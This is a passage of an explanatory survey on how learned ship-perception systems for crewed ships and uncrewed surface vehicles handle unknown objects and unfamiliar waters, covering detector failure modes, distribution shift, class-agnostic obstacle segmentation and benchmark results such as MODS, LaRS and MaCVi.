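# Unknown objects and unfamiliar waters in learned ship perception

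## What makes an object or a stretch of water unknown to a detector

Learned ship perception uses neural networks to find vessels, buoys, people and obstacles in data from a ship's cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses). On crewed ships it supports the human lookout. Uncrewed surface vehicles, or USVs, depend on it to avoid collisions while they inspect structures, monitor water quality or carry cargo. The detector is the component that marks each object, usually with a box, a class label such as "ferry" and a confidence score.

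A detector learns from images that people have labelled, and it can report only the categories they labelled, which are called known classes. An object outside these classes, such as a drifting log, is an unknown object. The surroundings can also be unfamiliar, for instance when a detector trained in a sunny archipelago is used on a muddy river at dusk. Engineers call both cases out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs that differ markedly from the training data.

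### How training fixes the list

Annotators draw a box around each object of interest and label it from a fixed list. Training then adjusts the network until its boxes and labels agree with theirs. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors moved from one setting to another, describes the stages by which a trained detector works. The network extracts visual features from the image, proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and tightens its box. One-stage designs such as the YOLO family, common in maritime work, use a built-in grid of candidate positions instead of a separate proposal step.

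Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a detector typically generates about a thousand candidate boxes per image and discards every box that scores below a threshold. Most candidates therefore never reach the user. Engineers usually set the threshold to maximize accuracy on the known classes, without considering unknown objects.

The classifier has a score for each known class and, in many designs, one for "background", but none for "unknown object". According to *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), a network built this way has to give an unfamiliar object one of its known labels, and often does so with high confidence. If there is a background class, the network can instead classify the object as background, which is worse. This class covers the scenery, surfaces and non-target objects that *Uncertainty for Identifying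 Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) describes as the data a detector learns to ignore. It also includes objects that nobody annotated, such as the unlabelled cow in a training image that *Improved Region Proposal Network for Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection* (2023) gives as an example. If the training footage contained floating logs that no annotator boxed, the network has been trained to ignore logs.

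### One log, three failures

Suppose a log lies low in the water ahead of a vessel, and the detector's list holds only ships and buoys.

The detector may draw no box around an unknown object. According to *Training-free Boost for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Confidence Aggregation* (2024), regions around novel objects receive lower "objectness" scores because training contained no such objects. If a floating log's score falls below the threshold, nothing appears on the screen.

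A detector may draw a box around a log but give it the wrong label, such as "boat". The vessel's navigation software then has an obstacle to avoid, though it may predict the obstacle's movement badly, since a log cannot turn or give way as a boat can. *LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023), a collection of labelled scenes from lakes, rivers and seas, treats a wrong obstacle type as less critical than a missed obstacle.

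A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as water, sky or obstacle, may also classify the log as water. A wet, dark log can resemble the shaded side of a wave, and the network then marks its position as navigable. Labelling part of the log correctly may not be enough, because under the scoring rule that Žust and colleagues use for segmentation, an obstacle counts as found only if the predicted obstacle pixels cover more than 70% of it.

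General image tests show that detectors often miss unknown objects entirely. Montoya and colleagues trained several detectors on everyday photographs or driving scenes and showed them objects from outside the training classes. The detectors missed most of these objects. The methods under test correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, and 3% to 9% of the least similar objects, depending on the method. In an older version of the test, one standard detector trained on driving scenes gave no box at all on 59% of the images in one set. Similar objects attracted more boxes but also more wrong labels. By analogy, a detector trained on small boats would be more likely to mislabel a canoe than a log, and more likely to miss the log. The percentages depend on the confidence threshold and do not carry over to the sea.

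The three failures need different remedies, and Deshmukh and colleagues give an equation that shows why:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) P(b | x) db

Here x is the image, b is the set of proposed regions, and y is the final boxes and labels. If P(b | x) is almost zero for regions around the log, improving the labelling stage, P(y | b, x), cannot recover it. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) draws the same conclusion for unknown objects specifically. A check on the label, such as a rejection score that flags boxes unlike any known class, can therefore catch a log labelled "boat" but not a log that has no box.

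To recover a missing box, engineers have to change an earlier stage. They can add labelled logs to the training data, lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or change what the proposal stage learns. The design in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) predicts how well a box is centred on whatever it contains, instead of classifying the contents as "object" or "background". That gives an unlabelled kind of object a better chance of a high score.

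When a detector mistakes a log for water, the remedy is to change how it models the water. In *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles*, Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015) judged class-specific detectors unsuitable because the possible obstacles, from floating wood to scuba divers, are not known in advance. Their method divides an image into three stacked regions (water at the bottom, land or haze in the middle, sky at the top) and puts pixels that fit none of them in a separate category. It treats every pixel outside the water region as an obstacle. This is an early form of class-agnostic obstacle detection, which looks for anything that is not navigable water. The method can still miss a log that is the same colour as the surrounding water, and then only another sensor or a human lookout can detect it.

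### Three ways the data can change

Write the training data as a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is an image and y its correct annotations. The distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Training gives a detector good results on data from the same distribution as the training data. Distribution shift means that the data in use come from a different distribution, and it matters which factor has changed.

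In a shift of appearance, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Fog, for example, changes how a ferry looks but not its class. *ABOShips* (Iancu, Zelioli and colleagues, 2021) uses footage filmed from a sightseeing boat at Turku, Finland, over 13 days in June and July 2018, between 10:15 and 16:45. The images include sun, rain and cloud but, given the schedule, no night or ice. The same ferries on a December evening would be a new input to a detector trained on this footage. Glare, strong reflections, a dirty lens or a different camera can have a similar effect. Location also matters, and the public data cover few places. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar, 2024) counts 38 datasets for USVs, with ten from China and five each from the United States and Slovenia.

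In a shift of class frequency, p(y) changes but each class looks the same as before. *YOLOv7-CSAW for maritime target detection* describes a drone dataset for search and rescue whose training set contains 25,000 people, 904 kayaks and 506 boats. If a blurred patch fits a kayak twice as well as it fits a person, a classifier that has learned these frequencies will still favour "person" by about 14 to 1 (25,000 / (2 × 904)). On a lake with equal numbers of kayaks and swimmers, it should favour "kayak" by 2 to 1 for the same patch. Reweighting the classes can correct this, provided someone knows the new frequencies.

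A new class is harder to correct for. If the label list has no entry for logs, "log" has zero probability in the training distribution, and reweighting cannot change that. The system needs new labels or a way to output "unknown object".

All three can occur together in real waters. When a river floods, the water turns brown, most pleasure boats stay in harbour, and logs come down with the current.

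Researchers also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a detector's output. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a hull half hidden by fog, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, as with the log, and suitable examples would reduce it.

### The same kayak, known and unknown

Whether an object is unknown depends on the detector's label list, and these lists differ widely between maritime datasets. Trinh and colleagues compared the labels in USV datasets and found little overlap. Of the datasets they compared, only the Singapore Maritime Dataset had a class for kayaks. *KOLOMVERSE* (2022), a very large Korean collection, has five classes: ship, buoy, fishnet buoy, lighthouse and wind farm. The table also includes LaRS and the rescue dataset.

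| Dataset | Kayak | Person in the water | Drifting log |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOLOMVERSE | no class of its own | no class | no class |
| Singapore Maritime Dataset | "kayak" | class listed, no labelled examples | no class of its own |
| LaRS | no class of its own | "swimmer" | "other" at best |
| Drone rescue dataset | "kayak" | "human" | no class |

An object can also be unknown to a detector when its class is on the list of labels but the training data contain no examples of it. *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset* (2022) revised the Singapore data and deleted the class "swimming person" because it contained no labelled objects. An earlier split of the same data had left no kayaks in the training set, so a detector trained on it would have had "kayak" as a possible label but no examples to learn from.

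Catch-all classes also make it harder to separate known objects from unknown ones. LaRS has eight object classes, including an open "other" class for remaining obstacles, and *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) lists the same eight for its current challenge. A log in a LaRS training image can therefore count as a labelled object. But a network learns "other" from the objects that annotators put in it, and may not detect a different kind of object. In the Singapore data, "other" included both blurred shapes and clearly recognisable people.

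### Why logs, swimmers and kayaks are hard cases

On most routes, cameras record mainly ships. They rarely capture debris, which drifts in after storms, or a person in the water near a moving ship. Many image collections were also built to classify ships and have no label for anything else. To make the LaRS dataset more varied, Žust and colleagues had to search public videos with phrases such as "polar kayaking". They also note that buoys, people and animals vary so much in appearance that finding them comes close to anomaly detection.

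Radar often can't compensate when a detector misses an object. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range leaves one sixteenth of the signal. A plastic kayak, a log or a swimmer's head returns a weaker echo than a steel hull, and that echo can disappear among those from waves. The lidar on the Turku boat reached 300 metres and measured distances usefully, but Iancu and colleagues did not consider its sparse points reliable enough to identify objects.

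### Scores, operating limits and approval

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. If 80 obstacles are present and the detector reports 50 objects, 40 of them real, precision is 80% and recall is 50%. Both figures depend on the annotations. If no annotator marked a floating log, missing it does not lower recall, and detecting it usually counts as a false alarm. A detector that never finds logs can therefore score well on a dataset where none are annotated.

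An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, for example daylight and good visibility on a named ferry route. Fog can take a vessel outside its ODD, and a visibility sensor may detect this. But a log can drift across the route while every stated condition is met, so an ODD does not by itself deal with unknown objects.

A classification society, such as DNV in Norway or Lloyd's Register in Britain, sets technical rules for ships and checks ships and equipment against them. Checking a learned detector means judging whether the evidence covers the waters and objects the ship will encounter.

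## Benchmark tests of finding obstacles without naming them

A vessel can steer around a log without identifying it, as long as it knows where the log is. Class-agnostic methods therefore label every pixel only as water, sky or obstacle, and the vessel keeps to the water. Logs, canoes and piers all count as obstacles, even if nobody considered logs when choosing the labels. Much of this work has come from the University of Ljubljana, whose researchers also built the MODS and LaRS benchmarks.

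### Fitting three regions to each image

The 2015 method of Kristan and colleagues contains no neural network. It fits a small statistical model afresh to every video frame:

1. Shrink the image to 50 × 50 pixels and describe each pixel by five numbers: its horizontal and vertical position and three colour values.
2. Make a first guess at the regions. The top fifth of the image stands for sky, the next fifth for land or haze, and the bottom 40% for water. The guess leaves out the band in between, where the horizon usually lies. From the second frame on, the result for the previous frame also goes into the guess.
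3. Calculate how well each region explains each pixel, smooth these probabilities over neighbouring pixels, and re-estimate the regions' colours and positions. About three rounds are enough.
4. Label a pixel as water if water is its most probable explanation. Keep the largest connected patch of water and report every blob of other pixels inside it as an obstacle.

The calculation in step 3 uses this formula for the probability of a pixel:

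p(y) = π₁N₁(y) + π₂N₂(y) + π₃N₃(y) + π₄U

Here y is the pixel's five numbers. N₁, N₂ and N₃ are bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions for water, land or haze, and sky. U is a constant, 1/2,500, and the weights π are the prior probabilities of the four explanations at that pixel. The term π₄U is the largest where a pixel fits all three distributions badly, so the formula doesn't need to describe any particular obstacle. An orange buoy, for example, differs so much in colour from the water around it that N₁ is close to zero there, and π₄U becomes the largest term.

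The method needed only 20 training images. Kristan and colleagues labelled the regions in them by hand and used them to estimate roughly where each region lies and what colours it has. Their footage came without a motion-sensor tilt reading for each frame, so they assumed that the horizon stays near the middle of the image.

The test used 12 videos from the port of Koper in Slovenia, filmed mostly from a 2.2-metre boat whose pilot sometimes steered straight at obstacles. In the ten videos with normal conditions, precision was 88.5% and recall 77.2% for obstacles surrounded by water, with about four false alarms per 100 frames. In the two videos filmed facing the sun, glitter raised the false alarm rate to about 13 per 100 frames. These two contained no obstacles, so recall could not be measured.

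Kristan and colleagues also estimated the chance of detecting an obstacle at least once in three consecutive frames as 1 − (1 − 0.772)³ = 98.8%. This assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely, and they acknowledged that this assumption may be too strong for video. It is especially doubtful for a log that matches the colour of the water, because the log will probably still match in the next frame.

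In most of the failures shown, the method erred on the side of caution, labeling some water as obstacle because of a strong reflection of the land or a blurred boundary between sea and sky. In a more dangerous case, it labeled part of a boat as water because the two looked similar, but it corrected this in later frames.

Bovcon, Mandeljc and colleagues (2018), in *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation*, report that the 2015 model fails when the boat rolls and pitches heavily, and misestimates the extent of the water when haze hides the horizon. They added an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures the boat's tilt, and used its readings to calculate where the horizon falls in each image. The model then excludes water above that line and sky below it, with a soft margin for sensor error. They also compared the detections from two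 cameras. On new footage, the two changes together raised the true-positive rate by more than 65% and cut the false-negative rate by almost 60%.

### WaSR and its learned obstacle class

WaSR, which Bovcon and Kristan introduced in *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (2020), replaces the model fitted to each frame with a neural network trained in advance. An encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder turns the features into a label for each pixel. According to *MULTIAQUA* (Muhovič and Perš, 2025), WaSR is distinctive because it focuses on separating the features of the different labels and uses IMU data in its predictions. Much as in 2015, the last step treats the largest connected area of water as navigable and blobs inside it as obstacles.

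Bovcon and Kristan trained WaSR on MaSTr1325, a set of 1,325 images in which people had labelled every pixel. This was far more labelling than the 2015 model needed. A small USV had collected the images in coastal waters over 24 months, with an IMU reading for each. The 2015 model detected obstacles partly by finding areas of the image that did not fit its three regions, whereas WaSR learned from labelled examples what non-water looks like.

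*eWaSR* (2023) presents a version of the network for small onboard computers and lists swimmers, buoys, seagulls, ships and piers among those examples. The network can still label a log "obstacle" if the log's features look more like these than like water, but they may not.

### MODS: almost everything nearby, very little far away

In *MODS*, Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues (2021) tested segmentation networks and detectors with named classes on the same waters. A pilot steered a small USV through two areas of the Slovenian coast on eight voyages, often close to obstacles or straight at them. From about 48 hours of footage, the team chose 94 sequences with 80,828 stereo images. Annotators marked one frame in ten and drew boxes around 63,579 vessels, people and other objects, including swans and buoys.

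The team fine-tuned four detectors on 24,090 maritime images to recognise the classes "vessel", "person" and "other", then tested them using the F1 score. This score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low.

| Detector | Correct class required | Any class accepted | Any class, within about 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.125 | 0.178 | 0.953 |
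| FCOS | 0.070 | 0.138 | 0.969 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.958 |
| SSD | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.933 |

Over the whole image, the detectors had good precision but often missed small objects. If precision is high, an F1 score of 0.178 corresponds to a recall of roughly 10%. Ignoring the class improved the scores only slightly in absolute terms. The main problem at a distance was therefore objects without a usable box, which ignoring the class does not recover.

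Within 15 metres of the boat, by contrast, all four detectors did well. But a slow boat moving at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in ten seconds, and a vessel at ten knots covers it in about three. The annotated images also contain only 13 people at that range, so the detectors' high scores are weak evidence of how well they detect swimmers.

MODS also evaluates 16 segmentation methods, including WaSR, but scores them differently from detectors. A detector's box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 30% of their combined area, while a segmentation network must mark roughly half of the object's pixels as obstacle. The two groups were also trained on different images, so comparing their F1 scores cannot show which approach is better. Bovcon and colleagues argue for segmentation in MODS because detectors cannot find piers, or floating debris that was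 missing from their training data. Žust and colleagues, however, concluded from the MODS results that segmentation could benefit from the detectors' approach.

### LaRS: swimmers, paddle boards, floats and "other"

LaRS let researchers examine individual kinds of obstacle. In 2023 Žust and colleagues trained 19 segmentation networks on it and compared them using the labels water, sky and obstacle.

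KNet, a general-purpose network, performed best, with a recall of 80.4% and a precision of 67.6%. It missed about one obstacle in five and reported about one false obstacle for every two real ones it found. WaSR reached 63.4% recall and 59.9% precision, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because Žust and colleagues had used WaSR to search for difficult images and included some on which it failed. U-Net, an older design, found 70.6% of the obstacles, but its precision was only 8.6%. It reported more than ten false obstacles for each real one it found, so many that a vessel using it would hardly move.

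All the networks did much worse at night and among strong reflections. Rain, a dirty lens and floating plants or debris also caused trouble, while fog and sun glitter caused less.

Žust and colleagues also tested eight panoptic networks, which label the water and sky and also outline and classify each object. They published how the best of these, a version of Mask2Former, labelled each kind of object. The middle column of the table combines objects that the network put in the wrong obstacle class with objects it left unlabelled because its confidence was too low.

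| Kind of object | Number | Named correctly | Wrong obstacle class or no label | Taken for water or sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat or ship | 5,554 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| Row boat | 401 | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Paddle board | 158 | 39% | 59% | 2% |
| Swimmer | 391 | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Buoy | 864 | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Animal | 374 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Float | 20 | 1 object | 19 objects | none |
| Other | 471 | 15% | 58% | 28% |

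The middle column is the strongest evidence for avoiding obstacles without naming them. A vessel that avoided only the swimmers the network classified correctly would respond to 48% of swimmers. If it avoided everything the network did not classify as water or sky, it would respond to 86%. For paddle boards, the share rises from 39% to 98%. The network classified only one of the 20 floats correctly and 13 as static obstacles such as piers, but it classified none as water.

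Žust and colleagues also scored the network this way, counting every obstacle class and every unlabelled region as "obstacle". Its F1 score was then 71.1%, against 73.4% for KNet. A network that names obstacles badly can therefore find them nearly as well as one that doesn't name them.

The result is less encouraging for "other", the catch-all class that comes closest to the unknown objects a vessel might meet. The network mistook 27% of these objects for water and a few for sky, about twice the share for swimmers. It did even worse on buoys and animals, probably because many are small. Žust and colleagues note that the network often labels small obstacles as water.

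### Challenge results in 2025 and 2026

The organisers of the Maritime Computer Vision workshops (MaCVi) have run yearly competitions on these benchmarks. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) used MODS for one challenge with boxes and one with pixel labels. A year later the organisers moved to LaRS and, for the box challenge, merged all eight object classes into one, "obstacle". Networks small enough for an onboard computer performed worse in that round. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) attributes this mainly to their low-resolution input, which makes small obstacles hard to find.

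*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* reports the current results, which come from the 2026 competition. One of the competition's tracks uses the labels water, sky and obstacle, and requires networks to process at least 30 images a second on a small onboard device.

| Network | Recall | Precision | F1 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSOS-Net (winner in 2025) | 67.9% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 85 |
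| DSOS-Net (winner in 2026) | 69.7% | 62.6% | 66.0% | 67 |
| PIDNet-S (second in 2026) | 56.4% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 68 |
| RSOS_R50 (third in 2026) | 67.0% | 41.6% | 51.3% | 96 |

The 2026 winner missed three obstacles in ten, and more than a third of the obstacles it reported were false. It did better than the 2025 winner on the smallest obstacles and worse on medium and large ones. A lower-ranked entry found more of the obstacles (75.8% recall), but only 32.1% of the obstacles it reported were real.

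None of these networks matches the accuracy KNet reached in 2023. But KNet processed only about four images a second on a powerful graphics processor, so the progress since then has been in speed on cheap hardware. The 70% scoring rule is strict, since a vessel might well steer around an obstacle with only 60% of its pixels marked.

Accuracy has risen in the panoptic track, where networks must also name objects. Networks are scored from 0 to 100 on panoptic quality, which measures how correctly they outline and name everything in the image. The best network in 2023 scored 41.7. The 2026 winner scored 53.5, about the same as the 2025 winner, while PanSR, a specialised maritime network that the organisers ran outside the competition, scored 57.3.

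Almost all of the remaining error is on moving or floating objects. PanSR scored 95.4 on water, sky and static obstacles but 43.0 on the eight object classes. Detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which are also the most common in the test images. The winning entry outperformed PanSR in rain, in fog and among plants or debris. The organisers suggest that training the first stages of a network on very large general image collections makes it more robust in such scenes.

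### Learning what empty water looks like

All these networks learn from labelled obstacles. Cvenkel, Ivanovska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Obstacle Avoidance in USVs via Anomaly Detection and Cascaded Datasets*, turned this around. They reasoned that many USVs work in one limited area, so a system could learn how that area looks without obstacles and flag whatever departs from it. Engineers call this anomaly detection. Training takes three steps, each with its own images:

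1. A network learns general visual features for the type of camera. For colour cameras the team used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday images. For thermal cameras they trained one on a public thermal dataset.
2. The system learns the normal appearance of the area from obstacle-free images, which need no labels. The team used 600 colour images and 3,263 thermal images from the Ljubljanica, a river in Slovenia.
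3. The team chose the threshold above which a departure counts as an obstacle. This took 32 images in which people had marked the obstacles pixel by pixel.

They tried two methods for the second step. PaDiM describes the normal features with a single Gaussian distribution, while CS-Flow uses a neural network that can represent more complicated distributions. For comparison, they ran the published version of WaSR without retraining it. The obstacle-free images were from a sunny June, and the test images were from that June and a rainy September. The recall and precision below are calculated from the published counts of hits, misses and false alarms within the precisely outlined water.

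| Method | June: recall | June: precision | September: recall | September: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 69% | 69% | 2% | 49% |
| CS-Flow | 99% | 38% | 65% | 49% |
| WaSR | 99.8% | 100% | 91% | 51% |

In June, CS-Flow missed only 11 of 886 obstacles, though it had learned from obstacles only in the 32 tuning images, but it raised 1,438 false alarms. WaSR missed two obstacles and raised no false alarms. In the September rain, PaDiM found almost no obstacles because it had learned what was normal from a sunny river. The rain also affected WaSR, the supervised network, which still found most obstacles but raised 1,381 false alarms.

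The false alarms depend partly on how one draws the edge of the water. When Cvenkel and colleagues replaced the precise outline with a fixed horizontal line, WaSR's precision in September rose to 86% and CS-Flow's to 65%.

On this river, labelled training worked clearly better for ordinary colour cameras. Cvenkel and colleagues point out that WaSR was trained on some 1,320 carefully labelled images, and that few such collections exist for other types of camera. They did not run WaSR on thermal images because earlier work had found that it needs retraining to work on them. PaDiM, trained with their three steps, found 55% of the obstacles in thermal images with a precision of 63%.

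Cvenkel and colleagues' approach can also miss things that look familiar but are in the wrong place, and they give the example of a tree in the middle of the river. Obstacle-free images of a wooded river are full of trunks and branches along the banks, so a floating trunk may be one of the objects the system is least likely to flag as unusual. They suggest leaving such cases to another sensor, such as a cheap single-beam lidar.

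### Finding obstacles by their shape

A stereo system, which uses two cameras side by side, can measure distance from the difference between their views. It can then fit a flat surface to the water and report anything that sticks out of it. Because it detects obstacles by their height above the water, it needs no object classes or labelled images.

Bovcon and colleagues explain in MODS that stereo systems work at close range but fail at long range and on things that barely rise above the surface, such as flat debris and swimmers. Calm water is also a problem because it has too little texture for matching points between the two camera views. An IMU helps because the system can use the boat's tilt to work out where the water surface is, even when the cameras can't detect it.

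The 2018 system by Bovcon and colleagues segmented the images from both stereo cameras, then looked for each suspected obstacle in the other image. A real object should appear in both, at positions that fit the geometry of the cameras. This check does not require the object to stand high above the water, but it can only confirm obstacles that segmentation has already found in at least one image.

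Muhovič and Perš note that lidar does not detect the water surface, so a returned pulse suggests that something solid is there. However, a log lying low in the water can fall between two beams and leave the same gap as open water.

Networks can also combine these sensors. One track of the 2026 MaCVi competition supplied colour, thermal and lidar data from the MULTIAQUA dataset. The score was the overlap between predicted and true pixels of moving or floating obstacles, where 100% is perfect. The winning network scored 78.8% on daytime images but 35.4% at night, when the other two entries fell to 13.5% and 7.4%. The thermal and lidar data did not make up for the loss of a clear colour image.

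### How far this solves the unknown-object problem

The LaRS table suggests that a network can often find an object it cannot name, but this does not imply that the network will find an object unlike anything in its training images.

LaRS was not designed to test whether a network can find kinds of obstacle that were missing from its training images. All images from one video are in the same part of the dataset, so no scene appears in both training and testing, but the same kind of object can. The scores for swimmers therefore come from networks that had seen other swimmers in training. A direct test would remove every swimmer from the training images and then measure how many swimmers the network finds in the test images.

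The usual ways of enlarging a small dataset don't fill this gap either. For MODS, Bovcon and colleagues expanded the 1,325 MaSTr1325 images to 158,555 by mirroring, rotating and recolouring them. This gives a network more colours and angles, but no new kind of obstacle. The training set for PIDNet-S includes extra images with small and rare obstacles pasted in, which helps with the obstacles that were available to paste.

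Low, dark objects such as waterlogged trunks remain the hardest case. Combining a segmentation network with a stereo system may help less than expected, because a trunk that lies low in the water is hard for both to detect. If each missed 20% of such trunks independently, the two together would miss only 4%, but this shared difficulty likely makes the true figure higher.

Reflections cause the opposite error. A mirrored tree or a bright patch of glitter doesn't look like ordinary water, so the network may detect an obstacle where there is none. Žust and colleagues warn that even a few small patches like these could make a USV stop repeatedly. An operator can raise the threshold to prevent this, but the network will then miss more real obstacles. The choice depends on the vessel, because stopping for a reflection is less of a problem for a small survey boat than for a ferry on a timetable.

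Identifying an object still matters after the vessel has detected it. Planning software has little basis for predicting how an unidentified object will move, and a person in the water may need rescue as well as a wide berth. Pixel labels can also fail to show that an object is separate from its surroundings. In one of the river images from Cvenkel and colleagues, WaSR merged a man on a paddle board with the bank behind him, while PaDiM separated the two. Such a merger could mislead software that tracks or predicts movement.

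As a compromise, panoptic networks can treat every region that isn't water or sky as something to avoid, and add a name where they have one. But the names can be wrong. In the 2023 LaRS test, the network labelled nine swimmers as boats and 20 as buoys. A planner that relied on those labels would have steered clear of all 29 swimmers but would not have identified them as people.

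## Tests that train in one place and measure in another

The networks tested on LaRS were trained on scenes much like the test scenes. Žust and colleagues searched possible splits of the videos and kept the one that gave training and test images the most similar mix of scene types, reflections and resolutions. This allows a fair comparison between networks, but an operator in Singapore can't tell from the results how well a network trained in Slovenia will work there.

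### One detector, two places

Researchers train a detector on images from waters A, then test it on unseen images from A and on images from waters B. If it scores 90 on A and 70 on B, the change of waters lowered the score by 20 points.

The unseen images from A should come from different voyages than the training images. Two frames filmed a few seconds apart show the same ships against the same shore, so a detector trained on one will probably do well on the other. Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *WUTDet*, collected 100,576 images from a supply vessel in the waters of Zhoushan, China, over three months, keeping one frame every one to five seconds. They removed frames that looked too alike and matched the training and test images for ship size and scene, but they describe no rule that keeps a whole voyage on one side of the split. The score on home waters may therefore be too high, which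 would make any drop measured from it look too large.

Waters B may also be harder for every detector, wherever it trained. A third score helps here, from a detector that trained in B. Write S(A→B) for the score of a detector trained in A and tested in B:

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)]

The first bracket is how much harder B is for a detector trained locally. The second is the performance lost by training somewhere else, which local training images could recover. Calculating the second requires a labelled training set from B, which is often unavailable.

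Even the second bracket mixes several causes. The water may be green instead of grey, the shore may have cranes instead of pines, and the local fishing boats may have a different shape. Camera height also matters. From 2 metres above the water, a buoy 100 metres away appears about 1 degree below the horizontal, close to the far shore in the image. From 20 metres up, it appears about 11 degrees below, with water all around it.

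Different labelling conventions can lower a detector's score even when the images are the same. Where one ship hides part of another, the WUTDet annotators boxed only the visible part. If the annotators of another dataset boxed the whole hull, a detector that follows the WUTDet rule would overlap the labelled box of a half-hidden ship by only 50%. A strict scoring rule would count this as an error.

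A study can separate these causes by changing one at a time. Using the same boat and camera in both places removes the effect of the camera. One team can label both sets by the same rules, or relabel a sample from B by A's rules and measure how much the score changes. Scoring only the vessel types that occur in both places removes most of the effect of local craft. Researchers can also recolour images from A to match the water in B, and score objects in front of land separately from those in open water.

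Deshmukh and colleagues suggest measuring each stage of the detector as well: how many real objects get a candidate box, how often the label is right when the detector is given the true box, how far the correct boxes are out of position, and how well confidence matches accuracy. They also warn that the sources of shift reinforce each other, so their separate effects may not add up to the total drop.

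### Which datasets come from different waters

Researchers often train on MaSTr1325 and test on MODS, but the two datasets probably come from the same waters. The MODS footage comes from two areas of Slovenia's short coast, where the same research group had filmed before. Kristan and colleagues filmed in the port of Koper for the 2015 test, and Bovcon and colleagues filmed in the gulf of Koper over about 15 months for the 2018 test. *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* describes the location of MaSTr1325 only as "a coastal sea area", but given the group's other recordings, this was most likely the same coast. If so, a score on MODS measures how well a network performs on new voyages there.

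*Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation* (Zhang, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes MODS as a merger of three older datasets, one of them from Singapore. That doesn't match the account in the MODS paper, and Zhang and colleagues' own results list only two parts, "kope" and "stu", presumably the two areas of the Slovenian coast.

The scores on those two parts show roughly how much results vary along one coast. Mask2Former, trained on MaSTr1325, reached an F1 score of 83.8% on "kope" and 88.9% on "stu". Another network, SAM-Adapter, did better on "kope" (95.0%) than on "stu" (92.8%). A difference of two to five points between two places is therefore weak evidence that a change of waters lowered the score.

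LaRS overlaps with the older datasets too. Of its 4,006 labelled images, 1,323 come from MaSTr1325 and 99 from the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD). Training on LaRS therefore probably exposes a network to some of the waters shown in both datasets.

### From Slovenia to Singapore

*Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) has the clearest test of moving a trained model to new waters. It trains WaSR on MaSTr1325 in two ways and tests each version on both MODS and SMD.

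One version used the full pixel labels, which take a person about 20 minutes per image. For the other, annotators only marked the water's edge and drew boxes around obstacles, which takes about one minute. The training procedure rules out impossible labels, such as water above the water's edge or obstacles in open water outside any box. The network labels the remaining pixels itself by comparing their features with the typical features of water, sky and each obstacle in the image.

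| Training labels | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pixel labels | MODS (Slovenia) | 95.4% | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Full pixel labels | SMD (Singapore) | 87.3% | 67.0% | 75.8% |
| Boxes and water's edge | MODS (Slovenia) | 96.7% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Boxes and water's edge | SMD (Singapore) | 92.8% | 71.7% | 80.9% |

(The much lower MODS scores of Mask R-CNN and YOLOv4 follow the rules for box detectors and aren't comparable.)

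With full pixel labels, WaSR missed about one obstacle in twelve on MODS and one in three in Singapore. Precision fell much less, so most of the loss came from missed obstacles. Training with the cheaper labels raised F1 by 1.4 points on MODS and 5.1 points in Singapore. Errors in new waters therefore depend partly on how a network learns from its images, as well as on where the images come from.

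The Singapore test changed the viewpoint as well as the location. MaSTr1325 shows the sea from a small boat, while most SMD cameras were on shore, and the test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

It does allow a rough version of the calculation with brackets. The researchers also fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on SMD training images, again with boxes and water edges. Precision was then 85.6% and recall 90.2%, which give an F1 score of 87.8% (the paper prints 90.7%, which doesn't match). If this stands in for a detector trained in Singapore, then 7.1 points of the 14.0-point fall, from 94.9 to 80.9, come from harder images and 6.9 from training elsewhere. With the printed figure, the split is 4.2 and 9.8. Either way, local training would not have removed the whole drop.

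### More data, from more places

The obvious remedy is a larger and more varied training set, and Liang and colleagues built WUTDet partly for this reason. They score detectors by average precision (AP). To calculate AP, one ranks all reported boxes from most to least confident, works down the list computing precision and recall after each box, and takes the area under the curve of precision against recall.

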